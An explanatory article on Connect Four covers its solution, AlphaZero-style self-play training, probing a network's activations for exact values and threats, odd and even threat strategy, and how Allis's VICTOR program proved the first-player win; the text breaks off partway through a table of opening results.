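# Connect Four as a test of what AlphaZero-style agents know

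## Connect Four, exact values and AlphaZero-style agents

Connect Four is a board game in which two players take turns dropping discs into an upright grid, and the first to line up four of their own discs wins. James Allen and Victor Allis solved the game independently in 1988, 15 days apart, showing that the player who starts wins with perfect play. A computer can now give the correct result of any position within seconds. That makes the game a good test for programs that learn by playing against themselves, of which DeepMind's AlphaZero is the best known. Anyone can compare what the program has learned with the right answer, which isn't possible in most positions of chess or Go because nobody knows the right answer for certain.

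### Rules and notation

The standard board has 42 squares in seven columns and six rows, and each player has 21 discs. A disc falls to the lowest empty square of its column, so a player never has more than seven possible moves. The first player to get four discs in an unbroken horizontal, vertical or diagonal line wins immediately. If the board fills up without such a line, the game is a draw. A ply is one move by one player. There are 49 possible positions after two plies (MathWorld, *Connect-Four*), but trillions over a full game.

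Allis (1988), in *A Knowledge-based Approach of Connect-Four*, borrowed his square names from chess. The columns run from a to g and the rows from 1 at the bottom to 6 at the top, which puts a1 in the bottom left corner, g6 in the top right and d1 at the foot of the centre column. Allis calls the two sides White and Black; the plainer names are first player and second player. Each numbered line of a game gives the first player's move and then the reply. One of his short games goes like this:

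1. d1 d2
2. c1 d3
3. e1 b1
4. f1

The second player loses this game by playing d3 on their second move. The first player, who already has discs on c1 and d1, then plays e1 to make three in a row with an empty, playable square at each end. The second player can fill only one of b1 and f1. Only b1 or e1 instead of d3 would have prevented this. Allis names a winning line by its two ends, so this one is c1-f1.

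### The exact value of a position

The exact value of a position is the result when both sides play perfectly from there. It is +1 if the player to move can force a win, 0 if best play leads to a draw and −1 if the player to move must lose. Takizawa (2024), in *Semi-Strongly solved*, gives the standard definition, a recursion that goes by the name of negamax:

V(s) = the largest value of −V(s·m) over all legal moves m

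Here s·m is the position that move m produces. The minus sign is needed because the turn passes with every move, so a value that is good for the player to move in s·m is bad for the player who just moved. The recursion stops when the game is over. If the last disc completed a line, the player who would move next has lost, so V = −1. If the board is full and has no line, V = 0.

The position below shows how this works with only three empty squares left. X marks the first player's discs, O the second player's, and a dot an empty square. There are 39 discs on the board, so the second player is to move.

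```
6  .  O  O  X  X  X  .
5  X  O  X  O  X  O  .
4  O  X  O  X  O  X  O
3  O  X  O  X  O  X  O
2  X  O  X  O  X  O  X
1  X  O  X  O  X  O  X
   a  b  c  d  e  f  g
```

The second player can choose a6 or g5.

Suppose the second player plays g5. The first player can then take g6, which completes d6-g6 and ends the game. The finished position has value −1 for the player who would move next, so g6 is worth +1 to the first player. The only other move, a6, lets the second player take g6 and complete g3-g6, so it is worth −1. A position takes the value of its best move, so the position after g5 is worth +1 to the first player.

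If the second player plays a6 instead, the first player must play g5 and the second player must then play g6. Neither disc completes a line, so the game ends in a draw with the board full, and every position along this branch has value 0.

Back at the start, g5 is worth −1 to the second player and a6 is worth 0. The position's exact value is therefore 0, and only a6 keeps it.

The same procedure, applied to the whole game, gives the empty board a value of +1. This value does not measure how long the win takes. Böck (2025), in *Strongly Solving 7 × 6 ConnectFour on Consumer Grade Hardware*, confirmed that it takes 41 plies against the defence that delays it longest, so the first player wins with the last of their 21 discs.

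### Weakly and strongly solved games

"Solved" can mean several things. Allis (1994), in *Searching for Solutions in Games and Artificial Intelligence*, fixed the terms that people still use. A game is weakly solved when there is a strategy that secures the right result from the starting position. It is strongly solved when there is such a strategy for every legal position. Both definitions require that a computer can carry out the strategy with reasonable resources, since otherwise chess would count as solved by the mere instruction to search everything. (There is an even weaker sense, in which a proof establishes the result of the starting position without supplying a way to achieve it. The board game Hex is the usual example.)

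The difference matters when a player makes a mistake. Tic-tac-toe is a draw with perfect play, so a player with only a weak solution can always avoid losing but may fail to take advantage of a blunder. In Connect Four, a first player who follows a perfect strategy from the empty board never reaches the drawn position above, so a weak solution can leave it out.

A weak solution may not be enough to check a learning program, because the program and its opponents make mistakes, and after two or three the game may be well outside the positions that solution covers. Takizawa proposes an intermediate solution that covers every position that can arise while at least one side follows a fixed perfect strategy. For Connect Four, this is roughly 9,000 times smaller than a full strong solution. It would still miss many games between two fallible players. Grading those games requires a strong solution,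 which Connect Four has in the form of databases and fast solvers.

### One AlphaZero training cycle

AlphaZero combines a neural network with a look-ahead search. In *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*, Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017) gave it the rules of chess, shogi and Go and started from random network weights. It reached a superhuman level in all three games within 24 hours. In *The Surprising Effectiveness of Approximate Value Iteration in Self-Play*, Boige, Boumaza and Scherrer (2026) trained a version on Connect Four, and their settings help illustrate the steps.

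The network receives the board as two grids of zeros and ones, one for the discs of the player to move and one for the opponent's. A shared stack of layers processes these grids, and its intermediate results are called activations. The stack feeds two outputs. The policy head gives a probability for each column, and the value head gives a single number v, which estimates the expected result for the player to move. Connect Four has about 4.5 trillion positions, so training can cover only a tiny fraction of them, and the network has to generalise to the rest.

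The cycle starts with self-play. Before each move, the program runs a Monte Carlo tree search (MCTS), which consists of many short simulations from the current position. Silver and colleagues used 800 per move in training; Boige and colleagues tried between 32 and 512. For every move a from a position s in its tree, the search keeps the policy head's probability P(s,a), a visit count N(s,a), and Q(s,a), the average of the evaluations found beyond that move. Each simulation walks down the tree and at every position takes the move with the highest score on the PUCT formula:

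Q(s,a) + C · P(s,a) · √N(s) / (1 + N(s,a))

N(s) is the total number of visits to the moves from s, and the constant C sets how much the search explores. The first term favours moves that have turned out well. The second favours moves that the policy head rates highly and the search has rarely visited, and it shrinks as a move gets more visits.

In this example, C = 3, the value that worked best for Boige and colleagues, and the position has 16 visits so far. One move has probability 0.5, nine visits and an average of 0.2, so its score is 0.2 + 3 × 0.5 × 4/10 = 0.8. Another has probability 0.2, three visits and an average of 0.1, so its score is 0.1 + 3 × 0.2 × 4/4 = 0.7. The search picks the first move. If the averages don't change, it picks the first move once more. The scores are then about 0.73 and 0.74, so it picks the second.

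When a simulation reaches a position that is not yet in the tree, the network evaluates it once. The search stores the new move probabilities and passes v back up the path, reversing the sign at each ply and updating the counts and averages. If the game has ended there, the search uses the true result instead. Q is the average result of all simulations through a move, whereas the negamax recursion takes a maximum. The two values get closer as more of the search's visits go to the best replies.

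After the last simulation, the program converts the visit counts into probabilities. If 384 of 512 simulations began with d1, d1 gets 0.75. A temperature setting can sharpen or flatten this distribution. The program picks its move at random according to these probabilities and also stores them as the policy target, π, for that position. The network is trained to imitate the search because search is expected to improve on the raw network. The improvement was large in Go. Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, in *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, rated AlphaGo Zero, AlphaZero's predecessor, at 5,185 Elo points with search and 3,055 without it. On that scale, a player with a 200-point lead wins about three games in four.

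The value target has to wait until the game is over. The final result z, which is +1, 0 or −1 from the point of view of the player to move, then becomes the target for every position of that game. Training adjusts the network's weights θ to reduce the loss

(z − v)² − Σ π(a) log p(a) + λ‖θ‖²

where p(a) is the policy head's probability for move a. The first term penalises a wrong prediction of the result. The second, a sum over moves, penalises a policy that differs from the visit counts. The last keeps the weights small, with λ setting how strongly, and some versions, including the one for Connect Four, omit it from the loss. The updated network plays the next batch of games, and the cycle repeats.

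This loop supplies an exact value only when a simulation reaches the end of a game. The squared error is smallest when v equals the average result of the training games, which are played by imperfect players. In the earlier position with three empty squares, for example, if the second player picks a6 in 90% of the training games that reach it and g5 in the other 10%, and the first player always punishes g5, the second player's average result is −0.1. Training then pushes v towards −0.1, although the exact value is 0. Such mistakes are bound to happen, because the program draws its training moves at random from the visit counts and adds noise to the search to keep the games varied. As play improves, the average should move towards the exact value, but one has to measure how close it gets.

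### Probes, and what they can show

The two heads are the network's only outputs, but its activations may contain much information that neither head outputs. Researchers usually look for this information with a probe, a small model trained to predict a chosen property from the activations of one layer. The simplest kind is linear and bases its prediction on a weighted sum of the activations plus a constant. In Connect Four, one would run the network on many thousands of positions, record the activations, label each position using a solver, fit the probe on some of the positions and test it on the rest. If the probe does well, the property is decodable from that layer. If it does badly, the information may be absent, or, as *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) points out, the probe may be too simple to extract it.

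A probe's success shows that a network's activations correlate with a property, but not that the network uses the property in its own predictions, because the probe is a separate model with separate training, as *Probing Classifiers* (2021) stresses. For example, a linear probe can compute the number of discs on the board from the raw input by adding up the ones. Finding the same number in a later layer would therefore be weak evidence that the network bases its moves on it. Because a probe can succeed on the raw input alone, probing results need baselines for comparison.

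Experiments on other networks support this worry. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) examined image models that count objects. In the middle layers, replacing the activations belonging to the objects changed the model's answer, although probes recovered little about the count from them. In the final layer, probes could read the count from these activations, but replacing them no longer affected the answer. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) split a model's activations into separate features and deleted some of them. Deleting features that mattered to both the probe and the model flipped the output far more often than deleting the same number that mattered only to the probe.

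Both studies rely on interventions, in which researchers deliberately change activations and check whether the output changes as predicted. *How Reliable are Causal Probing Interventions?* (2024) states that such a test should establish whether the model already uses a property, not whether further training could make it do so. For a Connect Four network, this would mean altering the activations that seem to encode a property and checking whether the move probabilities or v shift accordingly.

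This kind of test can address two questions about AlphaZero-style agents. The first is whether the network represents exact values, so that its activations separate won, drawn and lost positions even where the value head's estimate is off. The second is whether it represents threats. A threat is an empty square that would complete four in a row for a given player, such as g6 for the first player in the position above, and much of Connect Four strategy concerns which threats a player will eventually get to use. The two answers may differ, because a network could predict results fairly well from general patterns of discs without representing any threats, or represent every threat on the board and still wrongly predict who benefits from them.

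## Odd and even threats and the control of zugzwang

Players often can't use a threat right away, because the square that would complete the line still has an empty square beneath it. Neither player wants to fill that lower square. If the owner of the threat fills it, the opponent blocks, and if the opponent fills it, the owner wins. So both players avoid the column until the others fill up and one of them has to play there. Much of Connect Four strategy is working out in advance which player that will be.

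Zugzwang means having to make a move one would rather not make. Allen (1990), in *Expert Play in Connect-Four*, notes that it cannot occur in most games of the tic-tac-toe family but can in Connect Four because of gravity. An extra mark in tic-tac-toe never hurts the player who makes it, but a disc in Connect Four can, because every disc below the top row opens the square above it to the opponent.

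### A loss with ten winning squares

Allis introduces the idea with a game that reaches this position after 24 plies. The first player (X) is to move.

```
6  O  .  O  O  O  .  .
5  O  .  X  X  X  .  .
4  X  .  X  X  X  .  .
3  O  .  X  X  X  .  .
2  O  .  O  O  O  .  .
1  O  .  X  X  O  .  .
   a  b  c  d  e  f  g
```

The first player has ten winning squares, b2 to b6 and f2 to f6, where a disc would complete a line. The second player has only four (b2, b6, f2 and f6) but wins. The only safe moves left are in the g column, and the players fill it in turn, with the second player taking g6. The first player must then play b1 or f1, and the second player takes the square above it and completes a line on row 2 before either player can use the higher squares.

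Each column has six squares, so whenever some columns are full and the rest are empty, the number of discs on the board is even and it is the first player's turn. This is why the first player was on the move at the wrong moment, though inexperienced players tend to put it down to bad luck.

In fact, the second player could be sure of winning much earlier, after the first player's sixth move. By then the second player had c2, d2 and e2. Any horizontal or diagonal line of four runs through four neighbouring columns, which always include b or f. The first player would therefore need a square in one of these two columns, and the game would be over before they got one above row 1. The only exception was the line a1-d1, where the first player already had c1 and d1. If the first player had taken a1, the second player would have had to block at b1, giving the first player b2. The second player took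 a1 instead and, 20 plies later, won on row 2.

### Who gets which squares

Suppose six columns are full and one is empty. There are 36 discs on the board, so the first player moves next. The players then alternate up the last column, so the first player gets rows 1, 3 and 5 and the second player gets rows 2, 4 and 6.

The same count works for a threat that both players have been avoiding. If the threat is on row r, its column holds r − 2 discs when everything else is full, because the square directly beneath the threat is still empty. The board then has 36 + r − 2 = 34 + r discs. With r = 2 there are 36, and the first player has to play beneath the threat. With r = 3 there are 37, and the second player has to. In general, an even threat forces the first player to give way and an odd threat forces the second player to. The first player therefore wants odd threats and the second player wants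 even ones. (Nobody has to wait for a square on row 1, so the odd threats that matter here are on rows 3 and 5.)

A structure that wins for one player can thus be worthless for the other. In the game above, three discs on c2, d2 and e2 were enough for the second player to win. In the following position from Allen, the first player has those three squares, and the second player is to move.

```
6  .  .  .  O  .  .  .
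5  .  .  .  O  .  .  .
4  .  .  .  X  X  .  .
3  .  .  .  O  O  .  .
2  .  .  X  X  X  .  .
1  X  .  O  X  O  .  .
   a  b  c  d  e  f  g
```

The first player has threats on b2 and f2 but will never get either square. The second player can play a2, which leaves an even number of empty squares in every column. From then on, the second player can reply directly above each of the first player's discs, answering b1 with b2 and f1 with f2. The second player already has d6 and will get the other squares of the top row in the same way, so the second player wins there.

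### Two threats in one column

In another of Allis's examples, the second player has a threat on e3 and the first player has one directly above it, on e4. If the rest of the board fills up first, the first player plays e1, the second player plays e2, the first player blocks at e3, and the second player blocks at e4. The game is a draw. The first player could get e4 only if the second player took e3, which would already have won the game for the second player. Any threat directly above an opposing threat is useless for this reason.

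If the first player has an odd threat and the second player has an even one in the same column, the lower threat wins because play reaches it first. Allen calls this undercutting. But the lower threat doesn't always win when both are odd or both are even. For example, if the second player has a threat on row 3 and the first player has one on row 5, then in the normal order of play the first player blocks on row 3 and wins on row 5. Two odd threats in a column normally favour the first player, and two even ones favour the second player.

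A player with two threats, one directly above the other, doesn't have to wait for zugzwang. In one of Allis's positions, the first player has threats on g3 and g4. The first player plays g2, the second player has to block at g3, and the first player wins on g4. This fails if the opponent has a threat lower in the column, which is why the five stacked threats in the b column didn't help in the game above.

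### One threat each, in different columns

In the ending below, from Allis, the first player has an odd threat on b3, which would complete a4-d1, and the second player has an even threat on e2, which would complete c4-f1. A # marks a filled square whose owner doesn't matter.

```
6  #  .  #  #  .  #  #
5  #  .  #  #  .  #  #
4  X  .  O  #  .  #  #
3  #  .  #  O  .  #  #
2  #  .  X  #  .  #  #
1  #  #  #  X  .  O  #
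   a  b  c  d  e  f  g
```

There are 31 discs on the board, so it is the second player's turn. Playing b2 would lose immediately to b3, so the second player has to play e1, even though the first player then blocks their threat at e2. The players fill the rest of the e column without completing a line, with the second player taking e3 and e5 and the first player taking e4 and e6. With 37 discs on the board, it is the second player's turn again, and only the b column is left. The second player plays b2 and the first player wins on b3.

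The first player got the even squares of the e column, which normally go to the second player, because five squares in the b column stayed empty. An odd number of empty squares in that column reverses the order of play in the others.

The other combinations follow from the same kind of count. Let the first player's threat be on row p of one column and the second player's on row q of another. When the safe moves run out, five columns are full and the other two hold p − 2 and q − 2 discs. That makes 30 + (p − 2) + (q − 2) = 26 + p + q discs, and the first player is to move if this number is even. The player to move won't play beneath the opponent's threat, so they have to play beneath their own and let the opponent block it. Filling that column from the square beneath a threat on row r to the top takes 8 − r moves. This number is even when r is even, so a player who gives up an even threat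 has to move again once the column is full, while a player who gives up an odd threat leaves the opponent to move.

| First player's threat | Second player's threat | Who runs out of safe moves | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Odd | Even | Second player | First player wins |
| Even | Even | First player | Second player wins |
| Even | Odd | Second player | Draw |
| Odd | Odd | First player | Normally a draw |

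If the first player has an odd threat and the second player has an even one, the second player gives up the even threat, has to move again and loses, as in the example. If both players' threats are even, the first player loses in this way instead.

If the first player has an even threat and the second player an odd one, the second player gives up the odd threat and the turn passes to the first player. Only the column with the even threat is left, so the first player has to play beneath that threat, the second player blocks it, and the game is a draw. If both threats are odd, the first player gives up theirs, the turn passes to the second player, and the second player loses their threat in the same way.

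These results hold only if no other threats arise while the columns fill up. Allis gives a position with two odd threats in which a new threat does arise. The first player has a threat on f3 and the second player has one on c3, with c2 and f2 the next free squares in their columns. The first player has to give up f3, so play goes f2, f3, f4, f5. The second player's disc on f5 gives them three of the four squares in the line c2-f5. They now threaten to win on c2 and, if the first player blocks there, on c3. The second player therefore wins, although the table predicts a draw.

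### More than one threat, and unfinished ones

Allen reaches the same four results differently, by first checking whether the odd threats decide the game. If they don't, the next step is to check whether the second player has an even threat, which is then enough to win. The order matters because an even threat in another column can't save the second player from a winning odd threat.

The procedure also covers positions with more threats. Each column that both players avoid because of an odd threat keeps an odd number of empty squares. If there are one or three such columns, the second player runs out of safe moves first, and if there are two or four, the first player does. A single odd threat therefore doesn't win for the second player. Two odd threats in different columns do win if the first player has no threats, because the first player eventually has to play beneath one of them.

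Players can make use of lines that still need two discs as well. Allen's most common example is the "J", in which the first player has d1, d3, e2 and e3:

```
6  .  .  .  .  .  .  .
5  .  .  .  .  .  .  .
4  .  .  .  .  .  .  *
3  .  .  .  X  X  *  *
2  .  .  .  .  X  .  .
1  .  .  .  X  .  .  .
   a  b  c  d  e  f  g
```

The diagram leaves out the second player's discs, and the asterisks mark the squares the first player needs. The first player needs f3 and g3 to complete the line d3-g3, and f3 and g4 to complete d1-g4. As the g column fills, the first player will get at least one of g3 and g4, since they can play g4 if the second player takes g3. Either square makes f3 a proper odd threat, which is usually enough to win. The second player can sometimes stop this by getting discs on c4, d4 and e4. The first player then can't take f3, because the second player would win on f4.

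### Follow-up and the second player's control

So far we have assumed that the rest of the board fills up. A player can often make it fill up in their favour with a strategy Allis calls follow-up, which means always replying in the column the opponent has just used.

Every column starts with six empty squares. Wherever the first player moves, an odd number of squares remains in that column, so the second player can always reply there. The reply makes the number even again, so the second player can continue this way to the end of the game, taking every even square and leaving the first player every odd one. The first player can choose the order of the columns but can't change who gets which squares.

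The second player can also stop following at any time and take an odd square, but this lets the first player take an even one. Allis calls this ability to decide how the odd and even squares are shared out "control of zugzwang". The second player has it when the game begins.

They can't simply follow up from the first move, however:

1. d1 d2
2. c1 c2
3. e1 e2
4. b1

Follow-up gives each player alternate squares in every column, so neither can make a vertical line. Diagonals pass through odd and even rows in turn, so they always contain discs of both colours. Only horizontal lines remain, and the first player completes one on row 1 with their fourth disc, before the second player can complete the one above it.

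This bottom row also decides misère Connect Four, a variant in which whoever makes four in a row loses. Steele and Larremore (2024) prove in *Misère Connect Four is Solved* that the second player wins by following up from the start. The first player can avoid making four in a row for a while, for example by leaving the d column empty. But once the other six columns are full, they have to play d1 on the 37th ply and lose.

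Their proof relies on columns of even height, because in a column of odd height the first player could take the top square and leave no room for a reply. Steele and Larremore deal with boards that have odd-height columns by treating the bottom row separately. If the number of columns is also odd, the first player gets the last square of that row. The second player then has to start on the rows above, where the first player can use follow-up.

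In the normal game, the second player has to get at least one square on the bottom row before switching to follow-up. One of Allis's games begins 1. c1 d1 2. d2 d3 3. d4 d5 4. d6 c2:

```
6  .  .  .  X  .  .  .
5  .  .  .  O  .  .  .
4  .  .  .  X  .  .  .
3  .  .  .  O  .  .  .
2  .  .  O  X  .  .  .
1  .  .  X  O  .  .  .
   a  b  c  d  e  f  g
```

The second player has the odd squares of the d column and the first player has the even ones, the reverse of the usual pattern. Every column has an even number of empty squares, so the second player can follow up and be sure of at least a draw, even without having made any threats. Any horizontal or diagonal line of four must include a square in the d column. On each row, the player who has the d square gets none of the others, so neither player can complete a horizontal line. A diagonal line would also need squares in two neighbouring columns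 outside d. One of those squares is odd and the other is even, so they go to different players.

Follow-up can also work when some columns have an odd number of empty squares. In the first game of this section, suppose that after 12 plies the first player had played e3 and the second player g1. The first player could then play on any of the even squares a2, c4, e4 and g2. The second player could pair a2 with c4 and e4 with g2, and answer a disc on one square of a pair by taking the other. Once both pairs were filled, every column would have an even number of empty squares and ordinary follow-up would work. It doesn't matter which square of each pair the first player gets, because the second player is only waiting to win on b2 or f2.

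### How an odd threat changes control

The first player can take over control by making an odd threat. Allis describes a position where the first player threatens a3 and a1 is already full. The second player can't play a2 without losing, so the a column is effectively out of play, with five empty squares. One other column has an odd number of empty squares, and it is the first player's turn. After they play there, each of the six columns outside a has an even number of empty squares, and it is the second player's turn.

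Now the first player can follow up. The second player has to take the odd squares in these six columns and the first player takes the even ones. When the columns are full, the second player has to play a2 and the first player wins on a3.

The second player could complete a line on the odd squares before that happens. To prevent this, the first player would have to stop following up at some point and block the line, and may lose control again. But if the second player can't complete a line against follow-up, the odd threat wins.

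The two sides therefore start with different tasks. The second player has control from the beginning and needs only an even threat to win, provided that the first player gets no odd threat to counter it. The first player has to create an odd threat, often with little room for error. In one opening that Allen analysed, each of the first player's first 13 moves is the only one that wins. Steele and Larremore quote a remark from Allen that is consistent with this difficulty: even after proving the first-player win, Allen almost always beat experienced human opponents when moving second, but sometimes only drew when moving first.

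### When forced moves spoil a good structure

Counting odd and even squares isn't enough if the opponent can make a series of immediate threats. After 1. d1 d2 2. c1 e1 3. d3 c2 4. c3 e2, the second player has c2, d2 and e2 again, with the first player to move:

```
6  .  .  .  .  .  .  .
5  .  .  .  .  .  .  .
4  .  .  .  .  .  .  .
3  .  .  X  X  .  .  .
2  .  .  O  O  O  .  .
1  .  .  X  X  O  .  .
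   a  b  c  d  e  f  g
```

If the second player could now play a1, they would eventually win on b2 or f2, as in the first example. But the first player takes a1 and threatens to complete a1-d1. The second player has to block at b1, which makes b2 playable, so the first player has to block there. The disc on b2 also gives the first player a1, b2 and c3 on a diagonal, so the second player has to block at d4.

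The first player then plays b3 and has three in a row on row 3. They threaten to win immediately on e3, so the second player blocks there. This gives the second player three discs on top of each other in the e column, and the first player stops them with e4. The second player is to move in the resulting position:

```
6  .  .  .  .  .  .  .
5  .  .  .  .  .  .  .
4  .  .  .  O  X  .  .
3  .  X  X  X  O  .  .
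2  .  X  O  O  O  .  .
1  X  O  X  X  O  .  .
   a  b  c  d  e  f  g
```

The second player still has an even threat on f2, but the first player now has an odd threat on a3. According to the table, the first player should win if no new threats appear, but with 27 squares still empty, the table can't rule them out. Allis therefore checked the position with VICTOR, a program that turns these ideas into nine formal rules, and confirmed that the threat on a3 is strong enough to win.

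## How Allis's program proved the first-player win in 1988

On 1 October 1988, James D. Allen announced in the newsgroup rec.games.programmer that the first player wins Connect Four. Victor Allis, then finishing a master's thesis at the Vrije Universiteit in Amsterdam, announced the same result 15 days later. Tromp gives these dates in *John's Connect Four Playground*. Allis writes in his thesis that Allen's message appeared a few days before the thesis went to print.

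Allen's program used brute force and checked about 6 billion positions. Allis's program, VICTOR, instead tried to prove the result of a position from rules about threats and zugzwang, and searched ahead only when the rules weren't enough. When the rules were enough, the proof also showed why one side wins or draws, which a brute-force search doesn't.

### Why Allis didn't build a database

The obvious alternative was to store the value of every position. Allis calculated that there are at most 7.1 × 10¹³ of them. This bound is about 16 times the true number because it includes many positions that can't occur. For example, it includes 56 arrangements of two discs, seven of which, as MathWorld points out, have the second player's disc underneath the first player's.

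A program can build such a database backwards from the full board, since the value of a position depends only on positions with one more disc. It then needs to hold only two neighbouring layers at a time. The largest pair, with 36 and 37 discs, has over 1.6 × 10¹³ positions by Allis's count. Each position needs two bits to record a win for either side, a draw or "not checked yet", so the pair needs at least 4 terabytes, which was unrealistic in 1988.

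### VICTOR's nine rules

Allis wanted rules that guarantee a result, and used tic-tac-toe to show that sensible advice can fail. A player can complete a line whenever possible, otherwise block the opponent's line, and otherwise prefer the centre to the corners and the corners to the edges, and still lose. Allis therefore gave an informal proof for each of VICTOR's rules.

A rule lets a player refute certain lines of four, which means ensuring that the opponent never completes them. The board has 69 such lines, and a player who can refute every one still open to the opponent can't lose. The rules apply when the player has control of zugzwang and the opponent is to move. The second player normally has control, so the descriptions below take that side.

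Claimeven needs two empty squares, one directly above the other, with the upper one on an even row. The second player waits for the first player to take the lower square and then takes the upper one. This stops the first player from completing any four-in-a-row that contains the upper square. Claimeven is the follow-up strategy applied to a single pair of squares, and it works only if the second player never has to play the lower square.

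The Baseinverse rule applies to two squares that are both playable immediately. If the first player takes one, the second player takes the other. Because the first player can choose which square to take, the rule blocks only lines that contain both. If a1 and b1 are free, for example, it blocks the line a1-d1.

Vertical also needs two empty squares, one directly above the other, but the upper one is on an odd row. If the first player takes the lower square, the second player takes the upper one. The second player may also take the lower square first, so this rule doesn't depend on zugzwang. It refutes the vertical lines that contain both squares. For example, if the first player has e2 and e3, Claimeven can't secure e4 because e3 is already full, but a Vertical on e4 and e5 refutes e2-e5.

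Aftereven applies when the second player can complete a line using only squares secured by Claimeven. Suppose the second player has c2, d2 and e2, and f1 and f2 are empty. Claimeven will eventually give the second player f2, which completes the line and ends the game, so the first player never gets to use f3, f4, f5 or f6. Aftereven therefore refutes every line that needs one of those four squares, along with every line that its Claimevens refute.

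If the second player's line still needs squares in two columns, such as f2 and g2, the first player can choose which column to leave until last. Aftereven then refutes only lines that have a square above f2 and another above g2, so a line such as c3-f3 remains open.

Allis added Aftereven because an early version of VICTOR couldn't handle the game with ten winning squares from the previous section. It treated the first player's threats on b3 to b6 as a problem, although the second player would win on b2 before the first player could use any of them.

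The other five rules are more specialised:

- Lowinverse secures at least one of two odd squares in different columns.
- Highinverse extends Lowinverse to the even squares directly above them.
- Baseclaim combines two Baseinverses and a Claimeven, using three playable squares and the square above one of them.
- Before starts from a line that the second player might still complete, and refutes lines that need all the squares directly above its empty ones.
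- Specialbefore is a variant of Before that uses one extra playable square.

### When two rules clash

A player may be unable to follow two rules at once. In one of Allis's positions, the second player wants to block the line a1-d1 with a Baseinverse on a1 and b1, and the line a1-d4 with a Claimeven on b1 and b2. If the first player plays b1, the Baseinverse requires the reply a1 and the Claimeven requires b2. The second player can make only one of these moves, so one of the lines stays open. Most pairs of rules can be followed together as long as they use different squares.

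Some rules clash even then, because using one of them changes whose turn it is when the safe moves run out. Lowinverse needs two columns, each with two empty squares, the upper of which is odd. The second player waits for the first player to take one of the lower squares, then takes the odd square above it. Suppose the second player relies on a Lowinverse on a4, a5, b4 and b5, and on a Claimeven on a1 and a2. Once the players fill a1 and a2, a3 also becomes available. The Claimeven has then released three squares instead of an even number, which reverses the order of play.

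Allis shows this with a position in which the first player takes e6, the last free square elsewhere. The second player then has to play a1, which gives up a2, or b4, which breaks the Lowinverse. The second player can still win the position by playing b4 and relying on a Before instead. Allis worked out the conditions for every pair of rules and put them in a table for VICTOR to use.

### A complete proof for one position

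In the position below, from Allis, the first player (X) is to move.

```
6  .  .  X  X  .  .  X
5  .  .  O  O  .  .  O
4  .  .  X  O  .  .  X
3  .  .  O  X  .  .  O
2  .  .  X  O  O  .  X
1  .  .  X  X  O  .  O
   a  b  c  d  e  f  g
```

The first player could still complete 20 lines. The second player can refute all of them with one Baseinverse and seven Claimevens:

| Lines open to the first player | Refutation |
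|---|---|
| a1-d1 | Baseinverse on a1 and b1 |
| a1-a4, a2-a5, a3-a6, a4-d1 | Claimeven for a4 |
| a6-d3 | Claimeven for a6 |
| b1-b4, b2-b5, b3-b6 | Claimeven for b4 |
| a6-d6, b6-e6 | Claimeven for b6 |
| b1-e4, c2-f5, d3-g6, e3-e6 | Claimeven for e4 |
| c6-f6, d6-g6 | Claimeven for e6 |
| f1-f4, f2-f5, f3-f6 | Claimeven for f4 |

No two of these rules share a square, and together they cover every empty square except a2, b2, f1, f2, f5 and f6. The second player can answer a2 with b2, b2 with a2, f1 with f2, and f5 with f6, and so has a reply to every move until the board is full.

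The proof would fail if even one line were missing from the table, so seven good answers out of eight prove nothing. The first player could build a threat on the missing line, and the second player might have to leave the plan to block it. That could change who gets the even squares and make the Claimevens elsewhere unsafe. With a complete set of answers, the second player has a definite reply to each move, and nothing the first player does can interrupt the plan. The reasoning is therefore not circular, even though Claimeven assumes that the second player keeps control and the proof of control relies on Claimeven.

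The second player wins, though Allis concludes only that they get at least a draw. Their discs on c3, d2 and e1 need only b4 to complete the diagonal b4-e1. If the second player follows the plan, the first player eventually runs out of other moves and has to play b3, which opens b4. Allis notes that a complete set containing an Aftereven proves a win for the second player, but VICTOR didn't yet use this.

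To find such a set, VICTOR first lists every way to apply a rule that refutes at least one open line, which can be several hundred on the standard board. It then marks which of them clash and looks for a compatible selection that refutes every open line. It starts with the line that has the fewest possible refutations, tries one, removes everything that clashes with it and continues with the next line. If a line has no refutation left, VICTOR goes back and tries another choice. This could in principle take extremely long, but some lines usually have only one or two refutations, which quickly narrows the options. VICTOR took between 0.01 and 10 seconds per position.

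### Proving a win for the first player

The first player can use the same rules after creating an odd threat, because the threat gives them control of the other columns. The previous section ended with this position, where the first player threatens a3 and the second player is to move:

```
6  .  .  .  .  .  .  .
5  .  .  .  .  .  .  .
4  .  .  .  O  X  .  .
3  .  X  X  X  O  .  .
2  .  X  O  O  O  .  .
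1  X  O  X  X  O  .  .
   a  b  c  d  e  f  g
```

If the second player ever plays a2, the first player wins on a3, so the second player can't complete any line that needs a square above a2. Allis refutes all the second player's other lines with Claimevens for b6, c6, f2, f4, f6, g4 and g6 and a Baseinverse on d5 and e5. For instance, the Claimeven for f2 stops c2-f2 and d2-g2, and the Baseinverse stops the three lines on row 5 that contain both d5 and e5.

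Outside the a column, this leaves b4, c4, d6, e6, g1 and g2. The first player can pair b4 with c4, d6 with e6, and g1 with g2, so they always have a reply, and the second player eventually has to play a2.

VICTOR can also start from certain pairs of unfinished lines that will produce an odd threat later, including the "J" from the previous section. Without such a threat or pair, it can't prove a first-player win by rules alone, even if the position is easily won.

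### What the rules settled without search

Allis first tried VICTOR on smaller boards, four to six columns wide and four or six rows high. On all of them, the rules were enough to prove that the second player could at least draw after every opening move. When Allis looked into why, he found a strategy for all boards with at most six columns and an even number of rows.

On a board with six columns, the second player uses follow-up in the two outer columns on each side. When the first player first plays in one of the two middle columns, the second player replies in the other. After that, the second player replies in the same middle column as the first player, or in the other one if that column is full. This gives the second player at least one of the two middle squares on every odd row. Any horizontal line of four contains both middle squares of its row, so the first player can't complete one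 on an odd row. Follow-up in the outer columns prevents the first player from completing horizontal lines on even rows or diagonal lines.

On a board with seven columns, every horizontal line of four includes the centre square of its row, and the first player can take the bottom one on the first move. If they open elsewhere, VICTOR's rules prove at least a draw for the second player, provided the number of rows is even. Against openings at a1, b1 and c1, the proofs begin with replies at b1, c1 and d1 respectively. If the first player opens in the centre, the rules prove nothing about the nearly empty board that follows. On a board only four rows high, Allis could suggest moves for the second player by hand until VICTOR could prove a draw in every variation, which took about thirty positions. On the standard board, the same approach led to far too many positions.

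Allen's results give the exact value of each opening on the standard board:

| First move | Exact result | Result from VICTOR's rules alone |
|---|---|---|
| a1 or g1 | Second player wins | Second player at least draws |
| b1 or f1 | Second player wins | Second player at least draws |
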